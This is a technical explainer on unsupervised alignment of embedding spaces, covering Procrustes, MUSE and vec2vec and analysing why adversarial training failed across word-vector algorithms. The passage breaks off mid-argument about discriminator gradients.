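# Why adversarial training can fail to align independently trained embedding spaces

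## Aligning two embedding spaces without pairs, and how adversarial training attempts it

An embedding is a vector, usually a few hundred numbers long, that a model assigns to an input such as a word, a sentence or an image. Training places similar inputs close together, and the set of all the vectors a model assigns is its embedding space. Embedding alignment is the search for a function, called the map, that takes each vector in one model's space (the source) to a point near the vector that another model (the target) assigns to the same input. In most work on the subject, the map is a matrix W. Given a good W from English word vectors to Spanish ones, a program can translate "horse" by multiplying its vector by W and finding the Spanish word whose vector is nearest.

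Finding W is easy with a few thousand matched examples, such as words paired with their translations. Unpaired alignment is the same task without matched examples. Since 2016 researchers have attempted it with adversarial training, in which a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell mapped source vectors from real target vectors, while W changes to make the two harder to tell apart. This sometimes works as well as using a dictionary, but it can also fail completely. In *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?*, Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2018) aligned two sets of English word vectors. They matched almost every word correctly when the same algorithm had produced both sets, and none when different algorithms had, although a good linear map existed in every case. Explanations of this result disagree about which part of the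 procedure causes the failure.

### Why the axes are arbitrary

The individual numbers in an embedding carry no meaning of their own. Training objectives for embeddings typically depend only on dot products between vectors, or on cosine similarity, which is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one. Take any orthogonal matrix Q, meaning one that rotates or reflects the space without stretching it (QᵀQ = I), and apply it to every vector:

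```
(Qx)·(Qy) = xᵀQᵀQy = xᵀy = x·y
```

Rotating all the vectors together preserves every dot product, so the training objective has the same value for the rotated space as for the original. Which of the infinitely many equivalent rotations a training run ends in depends on its random initialization. *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax* (Smith, Turban et al., 2017) compares this to two cartographers who each draw an accurate map of England without a compass, so their maps differ only in orientation.

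This argument explains why the axes differ, but whether two separately trained models agree in shape is an empirical question. The first evidence that they do came from Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, who trained word vectors for each language separately and then used a small dictionary to fit one linear map between them. Smith and colleagues report that 5,000 word pairs were enough to translate a third of unseen English words into Spanish correctly by plain nearest-neighbour lookup. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, found that a linear map kept roughly orthogonal aligns modern sentence encoders as well as a non-linear map does. Dar attributes the expected similarity to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 conjecture that well-trained models converge on a shared geometry whatever their architecture. Vision and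 language models also resemble each other, though only coarsely, and Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, relate them by a single orthogonal matrix.

Smith and colleagues also give a reason why the map should be orthogonal. The similarity between a source word and a target word should be the same whichever way one maps, which forces the return map to be Wᵀ. A vector mapped there and back should return to where it started, so WᵀWx = x for every x, which means W is orthogonal. This conclusion holds exactly only if the two embedding spaces have exactly the same shape. For real models it is an approximation whose quality varies between pairs of models.

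### The easy case: known pairs

Suppose the pairing is known. Put the source vectors in the columns of a matrix X and their partners, in the same order, in the columns of Y. The orthogonal Procrustes problem asks for the orthogonal W that brings WX as close as possible to Y:

```
W* = argmin ‖WX − Y‖_F   over all orthogonal W
```

Here ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. An orthogonal W leaves the length of every column of X unchanged, so after squaring and expanding the norm only one term still depends on W. Minimising the distance then amounts to maximising the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of WXYᵀ. Now factor YXᵀ by singular value decomposition into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries. The trace becomes tr(ΣUᵀWV). The product UᵀWV is itself orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed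 1, and the trace is greatest when that product is the identity. Hence

```
W* = UVᵀ,   where UΣVᵀ = SVD(YXᵀ)
```

There is no starting point to choose or learning rate to tune. With 300-dimensional vectors, the matrix to factor is 300 × 300 regardless of the number of pairs.

The orthogonal restriction helps when the pairs are poor. Smith and colleagues built a makeshift English–Italian dictionary from words with the same spelling in both languages. An unrestricted linear fit on those pairs translated 1% of the English test words correctly, while their orthogonal method, which also adjusts the nearest-neighbour rule, reached 40%.

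### Two ways to score a map

Both common scores need the true pairing, which the experimenter uses only for testing. P@1, precision at one, is the share of test items whose nearest neighbour after mapping is the correct match. In word translation, any accepted translation counts as correct. P@1 depends on the number of candidates. The same map will score lower against 200,000 target words than against 8,000, so scores from experiments with different numbers of candidates are not directly comparable.

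P@1 is also harsh. A map that puts every word in the right neighbourhood but never quite on its partner scores zero, the same as a random map. FOSCTTM, the fraction of samples closer than the true match, can tell the two apart. For each item, count the candidates that lie closer to it than its true partner does, and divide by the number of candidates:

```
FOSCTTM = mean over i of (candidates closer to item i than its true match) / N
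```

The full formula, which *Benchmarking multi-omics integration algorithms across single-cell RNA and ATAC data* gives for single-cell biology, averages this over both directions, source to target and target to source. A perfect map scores 0, and a random one scores about 0.5 because the true match is equally likely to have any rank. A score of 0.15 means that, among 10,000 candidates, about 1,500 wrong ones are typically closer than the right one. That is far too inaccurate for translating words but much better than chance. For comparison, Schnaus and colleagues report 0.0006 for CLIP, an image-and-text model trained on 400 million matched pairs.

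### Matching clouds when nobody knows the points

Procrustes cannot be applied directly without known pairs. Dar states the problem for sentences, where the two sets of vectors are computed from texts that come from the same broad distribution but have no text in common. Words are an easier case because each language has a limited vocabulary and most words have a counterpart. In both cases, a known pairing yields W by Procrustes, and a known W yields the pairing by nearest-neighbour lookup, but the solver starts with neither.

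Without pairs, one option is to compare the two clouds of points as wholes. If both clouds have the same irregular shape, only the right rotation will lay one over the other. The simplest version matches summary statistics. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* by matching the first two moments of the clouds (roughly, their centre and their spread in each direction), but it failed. They think the statistics were too coarse, and argue that a trained classifier can detect any difference between the clouds, including differences confined to one region.

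The classifier idea comes from generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced for producing images. In their design a generator turns random noise into artificial data and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample is real. For alignment, the source vectors take the place of the noise and W takes the place of the generator. Writing D(v) for the estimated probability that v is a genuine target vector, the objective is

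```
min over W, max over D:   E_y[log D(y)] + E_x[log(1 − D(Wx))]
```

where E_y and E_x are averages over target and source vectors. Hold W fixed and let p be the density of the target vectors and q the density of the mapped source vectors. At any point v the discriminator's share of the objective is p log D + q log(1 − D). Setting the derivative to zero gives p/D = q/(1 − D), so the best discriminator is

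```
D*(v) = p(v) / (p(v) + q(v))
```

It outputs 1 where only target vectors occur, 0 where only mapped source vectors occur, and ½ where the two are equally common. Putting D* back into the objective leaves a quantity that depends on W alone:

```
−log 4 + 2 · JSD(p ‖ q)
```

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between p and q is the average of two Kullback-Leibler divergences, KL(p ‖ m) and KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2 is the even mixture and KL(p ‖ m) is the mean of log(p/m) over samples from p. It is zero when p and q are identical and reaches its maximum, log 2, when they do not overlap. In the ideal case, adversarial training therefore searches for the W that makes the two distributions coincide.

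In the ideal case, the discriminator can take any form, which *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs (2018)* makes explicit by taking the maximum over all possible discriminators. The discriminator must also reach its optimum before each change to the generator, and the averages must run over whole distributions. In practice, as *From Approximation to Emergence (2026)* notes, training uses small batches and finite networks instead. Goodfellow and colleagues said that training the discriminator to completion at every step would take too much computation and would overfit a finite dataset, so they alternated k discriminator steps with one generator step. In their experiments they set k to 1, which takes the least computation.

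Another condition of the convergence proof is a bigger problem for alignment than for image generation. The proof assumes that the distribution q can change freely, and it relies on the objective being convex in q. But a linear map W can only rotate one fixed cloud of points, as Hartmann and colleagues point out when they list the assumptions that fail, and a mixture of two rotated copies of a cloud is not itself a rotated copy. The theory therefore does not guarantee that small steps in W lead to the global minimum.

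The two clouds of vectors can overlap even when the words are mismatched. A flexible enough map can also fool the discriminator without aligning the words, for instance by sending every source word to the same target vector.

### The first attempts, 2016 and 2017

Miceli Barone (2016), in *Towards cross-lingual distributed representations without parallel text trained with adversarial autoencoders*, applied a plain GAN to word vectors and found that, across several architectures and settings, the generator soon produced the same or nearly the same output for every input. Miceli Barone suspected that word vectors make this known weakness of GANs worse, since each word is an isolated point. To counter it, Miceli Barone turned the model into an autoencoder by adding a second network that must recover the original source vector from the mapped one, which penalizes maps that discard information.

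With that addition, the English-to-Italian map became partly accurate. It matched "computer" to "computer" and placed "rain" among words for frost and storms, but it matched "France" to "Radiomobile". Miceli Barone left open whether better settings would fix such errors or whether matching distributions had already hit "a fundamental limit", and that doubt about the method has persisted.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Training for Unsupervised Bilingual Lexicon Induction*, got the first usable results, mainly by restricting the map. Non-linear generators failed, so they used a matrix and tried several ways to keep it near orthogonal. On Chinese to English, with vocabularies of a few thousand frequent nouns, top-1 accuracy was 39.3% for a free matrix when training went well, 28.6% for a strictly orthogonal one, and 43.3% for one with a reconstruction penalty. An orthogonal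 map fitted to 100 known pairs reached 32.3% on the same test. Accuracy was 72.0% for Spanish to English and 17.2% for Turkish to English.

Without noise in the discriminator, Zhang and colleagues had to tune the size of its hidden layer carefully, which they took as a sign that the generator and discriminator need balanced capacity. Training never converged, and the generator's loss fluctuated with occasional sharp drops. The good maps came at those drops, so the researchers saved the map with the lowest loss instead of the final one.

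### MUSE, step by step

Conneau and colleagues released the MUSE system with their 2017 paper, and most later experiments on the failure use it. For its inputs, they trained 300-dimensional word vectors separately on each language's Wikipedia with fastText, a word-vector algorithm, and kept the 200,000 most frequent words per language.

1. **Start.** W begins as the identity matrix, according to Hartmann and colleagues. The first "mapped" source vectors are therefore the raw source vectors, wherever they happen to lie relative to the target cloud.

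2. **Discriminator update.** The program samples source and target words uniformly from the 50,000 most frequent in each language, because rare words have less reliable vectors. It maps the source words with the current W and takes a gradient step that lowers the ordinary classification loss:

```
L_D = − mean log P(source | Wx) − mean log P(target | y)
```

3. **Map update.** The program holds the discriminator fixed, flips the labels and takes a gradient step on W:

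```
L_W = − mean log P(target | Wx) − mean log P(source | y)
```

The last term does not contain W, so only the first affects the map. The first term differs slightly from the min-max objective, in which W would minimise log(1 − D(Wx)). Goodfellow and colleagues recommended this substitution because log(1 − D) is almost flat when the discriminator confidently rejects the generator's output, as it tends to do early in training. The substitute gives much stronger gradients there and keeps the same fixed point.

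4. **Pull back towards orthogonality.** After each map update the program replaces W by

```
W ← (1 + β)W − β(WWᵀ)W,   β = 0.01
```

Each step changes a singular value s of W, the factor by which W stretches space along one of its principal directions, to (1 + β)s − βs³. A value of 1 does not change, 1.1 shrinks to about 1.098 and 0.9 grows to about 0.902, so each step removes roughly 2% of the value's distance from 1. W can therefore drift only a little from a pure rotation.

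5. **Choose when to stop.** A validation set of known translations would defeat the purpose, so Conneau and colleagues use a substitute. They take the 10,000 most frequent source words, find a translation for each with the current W, and average the cosine similarity of the resulting pairs. The lookup uses a corrected similarity that they call CSLS:

```
CSLS(Wx, y) = 2 cos(Wx, y) − r_T(Wx) − r_S(y)
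```

Here r_T(Wx) is the mean cosine between Wx and its ten nearest target words, and r_S(y) is the mean cosine between y and its ten nearest mapped source words. The correction penalises hubs, vectors that are the nearest neighbour of many others in high-dimensional spaces. In the paper's experiments, the average similarity between mapped words and their presumed translations followed true accuracy better than the Wasserstein distance (the least total movement that turns one cloud into the other), and it was used both to stop training and to choose settings. It does not measure whether those translations are right.

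6. **Refine.** From the best W the program builds a dictionary of frequent words, keeping only pairs that are each other's nearest neighbour under CSLS. It then applies Procrustes to those pairs exactly as if a translator had supplied them. The cycle can repeat, though Conneau and colleagues gained less than one percentage point from doing it more than once.

The table gives the default settings. Hartmann and colleagues report the identity initialization and the run length, and the other settings come from the original paper.

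| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Map W | 300 × 300 matrix, starting at the identity |
| Discriminator | two hidden layers of 2,048 units, leaky ReLU activation |
| Noise on discriminator input | dropout of 0.1 (a tenth of the input numbers set to zero at random) |
| Label smoothing | 0.2 |
| Optimiser | stochastic gradient descent, learning rate 0.1, decay 0.95, for both W and the discriminator |
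| Learning-rate cut | halve whenever the stopping criterion falls |
| Batch size | 32 |
| Run length | 5 epochs of 1,000,000 iterations, with 5 discriminator steps per iteration |
| Orthogonality step β | 0.01 |
| Neighbours in CSLS | 10 |

MUSE became the standard reference because of its strong results on vectors trained with the same algorithm in different languages. The next table gives P@1 in per cent for translation from English, using CSLS lookup with 1,500 test words and 200,000 candidates.

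| Method | Spanish | German | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes on 5,000 known pairs | 81.4 | 73.5 | 51.7 | 42.7 |
| Adversarial stage alone | 75.7 | 70.1 | 37.2 | 23.4 |
| Adversarial stage plus refinement | 81.7 | 74.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |

For Spanish and German, the unpaired method slightly outperforms the supervised one, which Conneau and colleagues attribute partly to refinement using more word pairs than the 5,000 in the supervised method's dictionary. For Russian and Chinese, it does much worse. The adversarial stage only has to find a map close enough to the best one that enough mutual nearest neighbours are true translations. Procrustes then uses those pairs to make the map more precise. If the adversarial stage finds the wrong map, refinement will fit a dictionary of wrong pairs.

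### vec2vec and whole-text embeddings

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the adversarial approach from words to whole passages with vec2vec, which translates between the vectors of different text encoders. Two collections of passages, unlike two vocabularies, may have no items in common, so there may be no exact counterparts from which to build a MUSE-style dictionary. They see a security risk because a thief who has only a database of stored embeddings could translate them into the space of a known encoder and recover information about the original documents.

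vec2vec replaces the single matrix with a set of small neural networks. For encoders 1 and 2 there are input adapters A₁ and A₂, which bring each encoder's vectors into a common latent space, a shared backbone T that works within that space, and output adapters B₁ and B₂ that lead back out. Chaining them gives a translation in each direction and a reconstruction of each space:

```
translate:     F₁ = B₂∘T∘A₁  (1 to 2)     F₂ = B₁∘T∘A₂  (2 to 1)
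reconstruct:   R₁ = B₁∘T∘A₁  (1 to 1)     R₂ = B₂∘T∘A₂  (2 to 2)
```

Training uses four discriminators. Two of them, one in each encoder's space, try to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, much as in MUSE. The other two act on the latent vectors, and training against them is meant to remove any information about which encoder a latent vector came from.

Jha and colleagues then add three losses that involve no discriminator, arguing that adversarial losses alone do not guarantee that a translation preserves meaning. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between a vector x and its reconstruction R₁(x). The cycle-consistency loss is the squared distance between x and F₂(F₁(x)), the result of translating x into the other space and back. The vector space preservation loss penalises differences between the dot products of pairs of vectors in a batch and the dot products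 of their translations.

The cycle and pairwise penalties train the networks to have properties that an orthogonal map has by construction. An orthogonal W preserves every dot product, and its transpose undoes it exactly, so MUSE preserves pairwise similarities and the round trip with almost no extra training. A stack of non-linear networks has to learn to do both. Jha and colleagues tested removing the penalties on one pair of embedding spaces, and removing either one reduced top-1 accuracy from 0.91 to zero.

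Jha and colleagues trained on two disjoint sets of a million passages and tested against 8,192 candidates. Between text encoders built on different pretrained networks, top-1 accuracy (P@1) ranged from 0.82 to 1.00. The pair with 0.91 accuracy had a mean rank of 2.64, so on average fewer than two wrong passages were closer than the right one, a one-directional FOSCTTM of about 0.0002. Translating to or from CLIP was much less reliable, with accuracy from 0 to 0.72 depending on the partner and the direction. All these figures come from the best of several random initialisations, which they tried because GAN training is unstable.

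## The failure when the two embeddings come from different algorithms

MUSE's P@1 between English and Greek ranged from 0 to 45% depending on the random initialization, according to earlier work that Hartmann and colleagues cite. A failure between two languages has many possible causes, because the languages differ in grammar and vocabulary, and so do the texts people write in them. Hartmann and colleagues removed most of these causes by aligning English with English. They meant this as a control, but some of the English pairs failed more completely than English and Greek had.

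### Five algorithms, one language

They took a March 2018 dump of English Wikipedia, reduced it to lowercase words, and drew two non-overlapping samples, each with 10% of the dump, or more than 400 million words. One sample contained 463,576 distinct words and the other 528,556, with 351,858 in both. They then trained 300-dimensional vectors on the samples with five algorithms at the recommended settings. All five algorithms learn from which words occur near each other, but use this information differently.

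| Algorithm | How it builds the vectors | Context window (words) | Average inner product with the mean vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD (Hyperwords toolkit) | factorises a table of how much more often than chance two words occur together | 2 | 0.0032 |
| SGNS (Hyperwords toolkit) | trains vectors to tell a word's real neighbours from randomly drawn words | 2 | 0.0002 |
| CBOW | predicts a word from the words around it | 8 | 4.2985 |
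| GloVe | fits dot products to the logarithm of how often two words occur together | 15 | 0.0002 |
| fastText | works like SGNS, but also gives vectors to fragments of words | 5 | 0.2988 |

The last column describes the shape of each cloud of vectors. A value near zero means the vectors point in all directions, and a large value means most of them lean the same way.

For each algorithm, Hartmann and colleagues ran MUSE between the vectors from one sample and the vectors from the other. For each pair of different algorithms, they used vectors trained on the same sample, which should make the task easier. They ran MUSE with its default settings and finished with Procrustes refinement. They tested 1,500 words, each of which should match itself. As a control, they fitted a Procrustes map on 5,000 known pairs wherever MUSE had failed.

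The table gives P@1. The diagonal cells give MUSE's score when both embeddings come from the same algorithm. The other cells give MUSE's score, followed by the score of supervised Procrustes on the same pair.

| | SGNS | SVD | CBOW | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGNS | 0.997 | | | | |
| SVD | 0.000 / 0.967 | 0.992 | | | |
| CBOW | 0.000 / 0.990 | 0.000 / 0.989 | 0.997 | | |
| GloVe | 0.000 / 0.985 | 0.000 / 0.992 | 0.000 / 0.999 | 0.997 | |
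| fastText | 0.000 / 0.994 | 0.000 / 0.994 | 0.000 / 0.999 | 0.000 / 0.997 | 0.997 |

A score of 0.997 means that MUSE missed about five of the 1,500 words. A score of 0.000 means that it matched none, since a single correct word would have rounded to 0.001. Hartmann and colleagues also checked whether the right word was among the ten nearest, and that score was zero for the same pairs. These scores were measured after refinement, so the adversarial stage had evidently not found enough correct word matches for Procrustes to build on.

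MUSE also failed to align the embeddings from the two Hyperwords algorithms, even though these algorithms share a toolkit and a context window. This pair had the lowest supervised score.

Even when both embeddings come from the same algorithm, MUSE needs a minimum amount of text. Hartmann and colleagues showed this by training fastText on samples of different sizes and testing each alignment on the 878 words that all the samples covered. Less text gives noisier vectors, which makes the two clouds less alike in detail. Dev, Hassan and Phillips (2018) measured this effect in *Closed Form Word Embedding Alignment* by using known pairs to rotate GloVe vectors from smaller samples of Wikipedia onto vectors from a dump of about 4.6 billion words. For the 10,000 most frequent words, the typical distance left between paired vectors was 3.1 when the smaller sample had 2.5 billion words and 5.1 when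 it had one million. In Hartmann and colleagues' main experiment, both samples were evidently large enough for all five algorithms.

### From the loss curves to local optima

Hartmann and colleagues plotted the discriminator's loss during training. When both sets of vectors came from the same algorithm, the loss rose and fell as in a min-max game, which they took as a sign that W and the discriminator were both contributing to the alignment. When the algorithms differed, the loss dropped quickly and later changes to W did not bring it back up.

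They reach their explanation by elimination, starting from two possible causes of a failed GAN alignment. Either the generator has too little capacity or training is stuck in a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. They rule out capacity because the supervised control found a matrix that works. Changing fastText's settings and normalising and centring the vectors left the cross-algorithm scores at zero. "The only explanation left", they write, seems to be that the different biases of the algorithms produce a loss surface "so riddled with local optima" that MUSE cannot escape. The basin of convergence, the set of starting points from which training reaches the right map, would then be very small.

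The abstract calls this explanation "one plausible suggestion" from initial experiments, and describes the work "more as a challenge paper than a technical contribution".

The caution is justified because the loss curves fit several explanations. A quick drop shows that the discriminator could separate the two clouds under the maps W passed through. It gives no information about maps W never reached. The drop would look the same if W were stuck in a local optimum, if it were on a plateau where the loss barely changes in any direction, or if the discriminator had separated the clouds so well early on that W received no useful gradient.

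The paper is also inconsistent about whether the discriminator or the whole GAN is stuck in a local optimum. Training the discriminator lowers its loss, so a discriminator with a very low loss is already close to the lowest loss it can reach. If anything is stuck, it is W, and a better-trained discriminator would not free it.

Elimination also works only if the list of candidate explanations is complete, and this list assumes that the right map scores best on the adversarial objective. Local optima are a kind of search failure, in which the right map scores better than the one training found. The list leaves out objective mismatch, in which some wrong map scores better than the right one, so better optimisation would not help. Hartmann and colleagues could have ruled out a mismatch by training a discriminator against the Procrustes map, evaluating the objective there, and comparing the value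 with the one MUSE reached, but they report no such comparison.

### What the supervised control establishes

The Procrustes scores of 0.967 to 0.999 show that, for each failing pair, an orthogonal (and therefore linear) map brings almost every test word closer to its partner than to any other word. So the two algorithms do not arrange words in ways that only a non-linear map could reconcile. But the scores do not show that the mapped embeddings have the same distribution as the target embeddings, which is what the adversarial objective rewards.

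Retrieval and the discriminator depend on different things. Under plain nearest-neighbour lookup, word i counts as correct if

```
‖Wx_i − y_i‖ < ‖Wx_i − y_j‖   for every other word j
```

By the triangle inequality, y_i is the nearest target word to Wx_i whenever the distance between them is less than half the distance from y_i to the nearest other target word. Words lie far apart in 300 dimensions, so the mapping can have large errors that all point the same way without changing P@1. The discriminator, which receives one vector at a time and never uses the pairing, can learn to detect such a consistent error.

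An idealised example shows how far the two can come apart. Suppose there are 200,000 source words whose 300 coordinates are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Let each target vector be the source vector plus one fixed shift c of length 6σ:

```
y_i = x_i + c,   ‖c‖ = 6σ
```

Because the source vectors average to zero, the shift cancels out of the matrix that Procrustes factors:

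```
YXᵀ = XXᵀ + c(Σ x_i)ᵀ = XXᵀ
```

This gives W = I, which is the correct map. The two closest words in such a cloud are about 18σ apart, so a shift of 6σ never changes a nearest neighbour, and P@1 is exactly 1. Yet a discriminator that only thresholds the coordinate along c at 3σ can tell source from target 99.9% of the time. The same is true at every other rotation, because rotating the source cloud leaves its centre at the origin.

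Real embeddings from different algorithms differ in ways that no rotation can remove. The average inner products above imply that the centre of the CBOW cloud lies far from the origin and the centre of the GloVe cloud lies close to it. Vector lengths differ too. When Dev and colleagues aligned GloVe and word2vec vectors trained on the same Wikipedia text, the best scaling factor was about 3 in one direction and 0.25 in the other. Centring removes the first difference and normalising removes the second, but Hartmann and colleagues still got zero after doing both, so these differences cannot be the whole explanation. Other differences survive both operations. In GloVe, for instance, rare words point away from the mean vector, whereas in the Hyperwords SGNS vectors a word's frequency makes little difference except for the rarest words. A discriminator could exploit such a pattern under any rotation.

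Dev and colleagues independently confirm that a good linear map exists between embeddings from different algorithms. For 353 standard word pairs, they compared one word's GloVe vector with the other word's word2vec vector and checked how well the similarity scores agreed with human judgments. The rank correlation was 0.06 before alignment and 0.63 after a single rotation, about the same as the 0.62 for GloVe alone and 0.66 for word2vec alone. On 8,869 analogies about meaning, accuracy across the two embeddings rose from almost zero to 0.62 after alignment, compared with 0.69 and 0.72 within the individual embeddings.

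They also measured the error that remained after the best fit. Mapping word2vec onto GloVe, with both trained on the same text, left a root-mean-square distance of 3.68 between partners, while mapping GloVe vectors onto GloVe vectors from other text collections left 4.56 to 6.15. By this measure, changing the text left more error than changing the algorithm, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that different algorithms simply produce less similar embeddings. The comparison is not exact, since they allowed rescaling only between algorithms, and their collections differed far more than the two Wikipedia samples in the 2018 experiment. Still, the error of a supervised fit is evidently a poor guide to whether adversarial training will succeed. Partners can be far apart while the clouds coincide, if the errors are random enough for words to trade places within the same overall shape, and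 they can be close together while the clouds remain separable, as in the example of the shift.

The opposite problem is that a wrong map can make the clouds coincide. *Comparing Unsupervised Word Translation Methods Step by Step*, a 2019 follow-up by Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard, gives an extreme case in which every corner of an n-dimensional cube holds one word. Flipping the signs of any set of coordinates carries the cube onto itself, so at least 2ⁿ orthogonal maps lay one cloud over the other. With known pairs, Procrustes finds the right one. Without pairs, the adversarial objective is the same for all of them, and the chance of finding the right one is at most 1 in 2ⁿ. Real vocabularies are much less regular, and the success of MUSE within one algorithm shows that their irregularities can be enough to identify the map. But the example proves that a perfect supervised score does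 not guarantee that an unpaired method could find the same map, even in principle.

The follow-up also reports an experiment that separates the two scores in practice. Hartmann and colleagues took fastText vectors for six languages, each paired with English, and scaled every vector to length one. Supervised alignment was as accurate as before, but the share of MUSE runs that failed rose from under half to 90%. A good linear map still existed, but the scaling had removed information about the vectors' lengths, which cosine-based retrieval ignores and adversarial training had evidently relied on.

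### The same pattern in text encoders

Embedding models have changed a lot since 2018, and the encoders in the vec2vec experiments were trained on top of large pretrained networks called backbones. E5, GTE and Stella build on BERT, GTR on T5 and Granite on RoBERTa. Each vec2vec model took one to seven days to train on a GPU. Dar describes the method as usually near-perfect but "expensive and unstable".

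Jha and colleagues measured the instability in an appendix by training vec2vec from 15 random initialisations on a pair of encoders with the same backbone and from 15 on a pair with different backbones. With the same backbone, 14 of the 15 runs reached 80% top-1 accuracy within 10 epochs, and the remaining run reached 72%. With different backbones, 3 of the 15 runs reached 80% within 10 epochs.

If the two pairs were equally easy, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance about once in 9,000 such experiments, so luck with the seeds is not a plausible explanation. The cause of the gap is less clear, partly because the appendix lists the same pair, E5 to GTE, for both cases. The cross-backbone entry is apparently a typing error, since E5 and GTE both build on BERT, so it is unknown which encoders that pair used. The experiment also covers only one pair of each kind.

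A more serious problem is that the shared-backbone pair was almost solved before training began. Jha and colleagues tested a baseline that looks up each source vector among the target vectors without applying any map. Between E5 and GTE, this baseline has a top-1 accuracy of 1.00, presumably because both models inherited their axes from BERT and further training did not move them far. Between encoders with different backbones, it scores 0.00, and the right passage has an average rank of about 4,100 out of 8,192, which is no better than chance. So the 14 successes came on a task that needed no map, while the runs across backbones had to learn one. The difference between 14 and 3 could reflect how similar the shapes of the embedding spaces are, how far apart their axes were at the start, or both.

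The 2018 experiment may have a milder form of the same problem. Hartmann and colleagues give no baseline without a map, so it is unknown how close their same-algorithm pairs were at the start. Random initialization should make the axes unrelated for most of the algorithms. But SVD's axes come from the factorisation itself, and two large samples of the same encyclopedia should produce similar leading axes apart from their signs. MUSE starts with W as the identity, so this similarity could have helped it on the SVD pair.

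vec2vec did sometimes succeed across backbones, whereas MUSE never did across algorithms. The three successful runs used the same networks, losses and data as the twelve that fell short, so the networks can represent a good map and training can reach it. Hartmann and colleagues give one score per pair and do not say how many runs lie behind it. If MUSE had succeeded on one run in five, as vec2vec did, and they had run it once on each of the ten pairs, all ten would have failed about 11% of the time. The further runs on normalised and centred vectors, which also scored zero, make that reading less likely. Even so, ten zeros are weaker evidence that MUSE can never align embeddings from different algorithms than they appear to be.

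## First explanation: the discriminator wins too early

When a GAN fails, people usually suspect that the discriminator became too good too early. In this explanation, called discriminator dominance, the discriminator separates mapped source vectors from target vectors almost perfectly near the start of training, and the map then gets no useful signal from it. The loss curves of the failed 2018 runs, which dropped quickly and never recovered, fit this explanation well. Hartmann and colleagues considered it but rejected it. The theory behind it comes from work on image GANs.

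### The perfect-discriminator theorem

In theory, the best discriminator against a fixed generator has a loss of 2 log 2 − 2 JSD, which stays above zero as long as the real and generated distributions overlap. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) trained an image GAN for 1, 10 and 25 epochs, froze the generator each time and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's error still went to zero every time, even after 25 epochs, when the generated images were already good. Its accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 iterations.

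Their explanation is that the two distributions do not really overlap. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of points where it puts any probability. Suppose the real and generated supports are closed and bounded, and the smallest distance between them is δ. Let the discriminator D equal 1 at every point within δ/3 of the real support and 0 at every point within δ/3 of the generated one, and let it change smoothly in the gap. This D classifies every sample correctly and is constant in a small ball around each one, so its gradient there is zero.

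Arjovsky and Bottou proved nearly the same result for supports that intersect, provided that both are lower-dimensional surfaces and cross each other instead of lying flush. Two sheets of paper that cross share only a line, and a line has no area, so almost no sample falls on it. The JSD then equals log 2, its maximum, however close together the sheets lie, so moving the generator's output nearer to the real data doesn't lower it.

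They also bounded the generator's gradient when the discriminator is imperfect. If the discriminator's values and slopes are within ε of the perfect one's, the gradient under the original min-max loss is smaller than Mε/(1 − ε), where M limits how strongly the generator's output responds to its parameters. So the gradient vanishes as the discriminator improves. In their image GAN, the gradient fell quickly for all three frozen generators, by as much as five orders of magnitude after 4,000 discriminator iterations.

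This argument does not carry over directly to word vectors. An image generator maps a short noise vector to many pixels, so its outputs lie on a low-dimensional surface, whereas W maps 300 dimensions to 300 dimensions. But MUSE samples only 50,000 words on each side, and two finite sets of points are disjoint unless a mapped word lands exactly on a target word. A perfect discriminator therefore exists at the identity matrix, at any wrong map, and at the Procrustes map, which leaves small errors. One also exists for the same-algorithm pairs that MUSE aligns with a P@1 of 0.99 or more.

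The theorem alone therefore cannot explain why some pairs work and others fail. The explanation has to rest on how quickly a real discriminator learns to separate the clouds. Memorizing 100,000 individual words is slow, particularly when dropout alters the input every time, but the discriminator might need only a few batches to learn that one cloud has longer vectors than the other.

### A small gradient or a useless direction

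Let s(v) be the discriminator's raw score for a point v, which a sigmoid turns into the probability D = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) that v is a real target vector. The map can change D(Wx) only by changing the score, so the slopes of the two generator losses with respect to s are what matters:

```
original loss   log(1 − D):    slope = −D
flipped loss    −log D:        slope = −(1 − D)
```

Suppose the discriminator gives a mapped word a probability of 0.01 of being real. The gradient with respect to the discriminator's score then has size 0.01 under the original loss and 0.99 under the flipped loss. At a probability of 0.0001, the sizes are 0.0001 and 0.9999. They are equal only at 0.5, where the discriminator is undecided.

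MUSE uses the flipped loss, so it does not suffer from a vanishing gradient at the score. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) makes the same point about GANs in general. The vanishing-gradient result holds for the min-max loss, while the flipped loss can bring together two Gaussian clouds that start far apart. MUSE's label smoothing also helps. With a coefficient of 0.2, on the usual reading, the discriminator trains towards 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 1 and 0. Even a discriminator that separates the clouds perfectly should then settle near D = 0.2, where the flipped loss gives a gradient of size 0.8 at the score, or 0.6 if the map's own labels are smoothed too.

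But the map needs more than a large gradient at the score. The gradient on W also depends on g = ∇s(Wx), the direction in which the score rises fastest at the mapped point:

```
gradient on W from one word = −(1 − D(Wx)) · g xᵀ
```

The original loss is the same except that it has D in place of 1 − D. Flipping the labels therefore makes each word's contribution larger without changing its direction, which depends on the discriminator.

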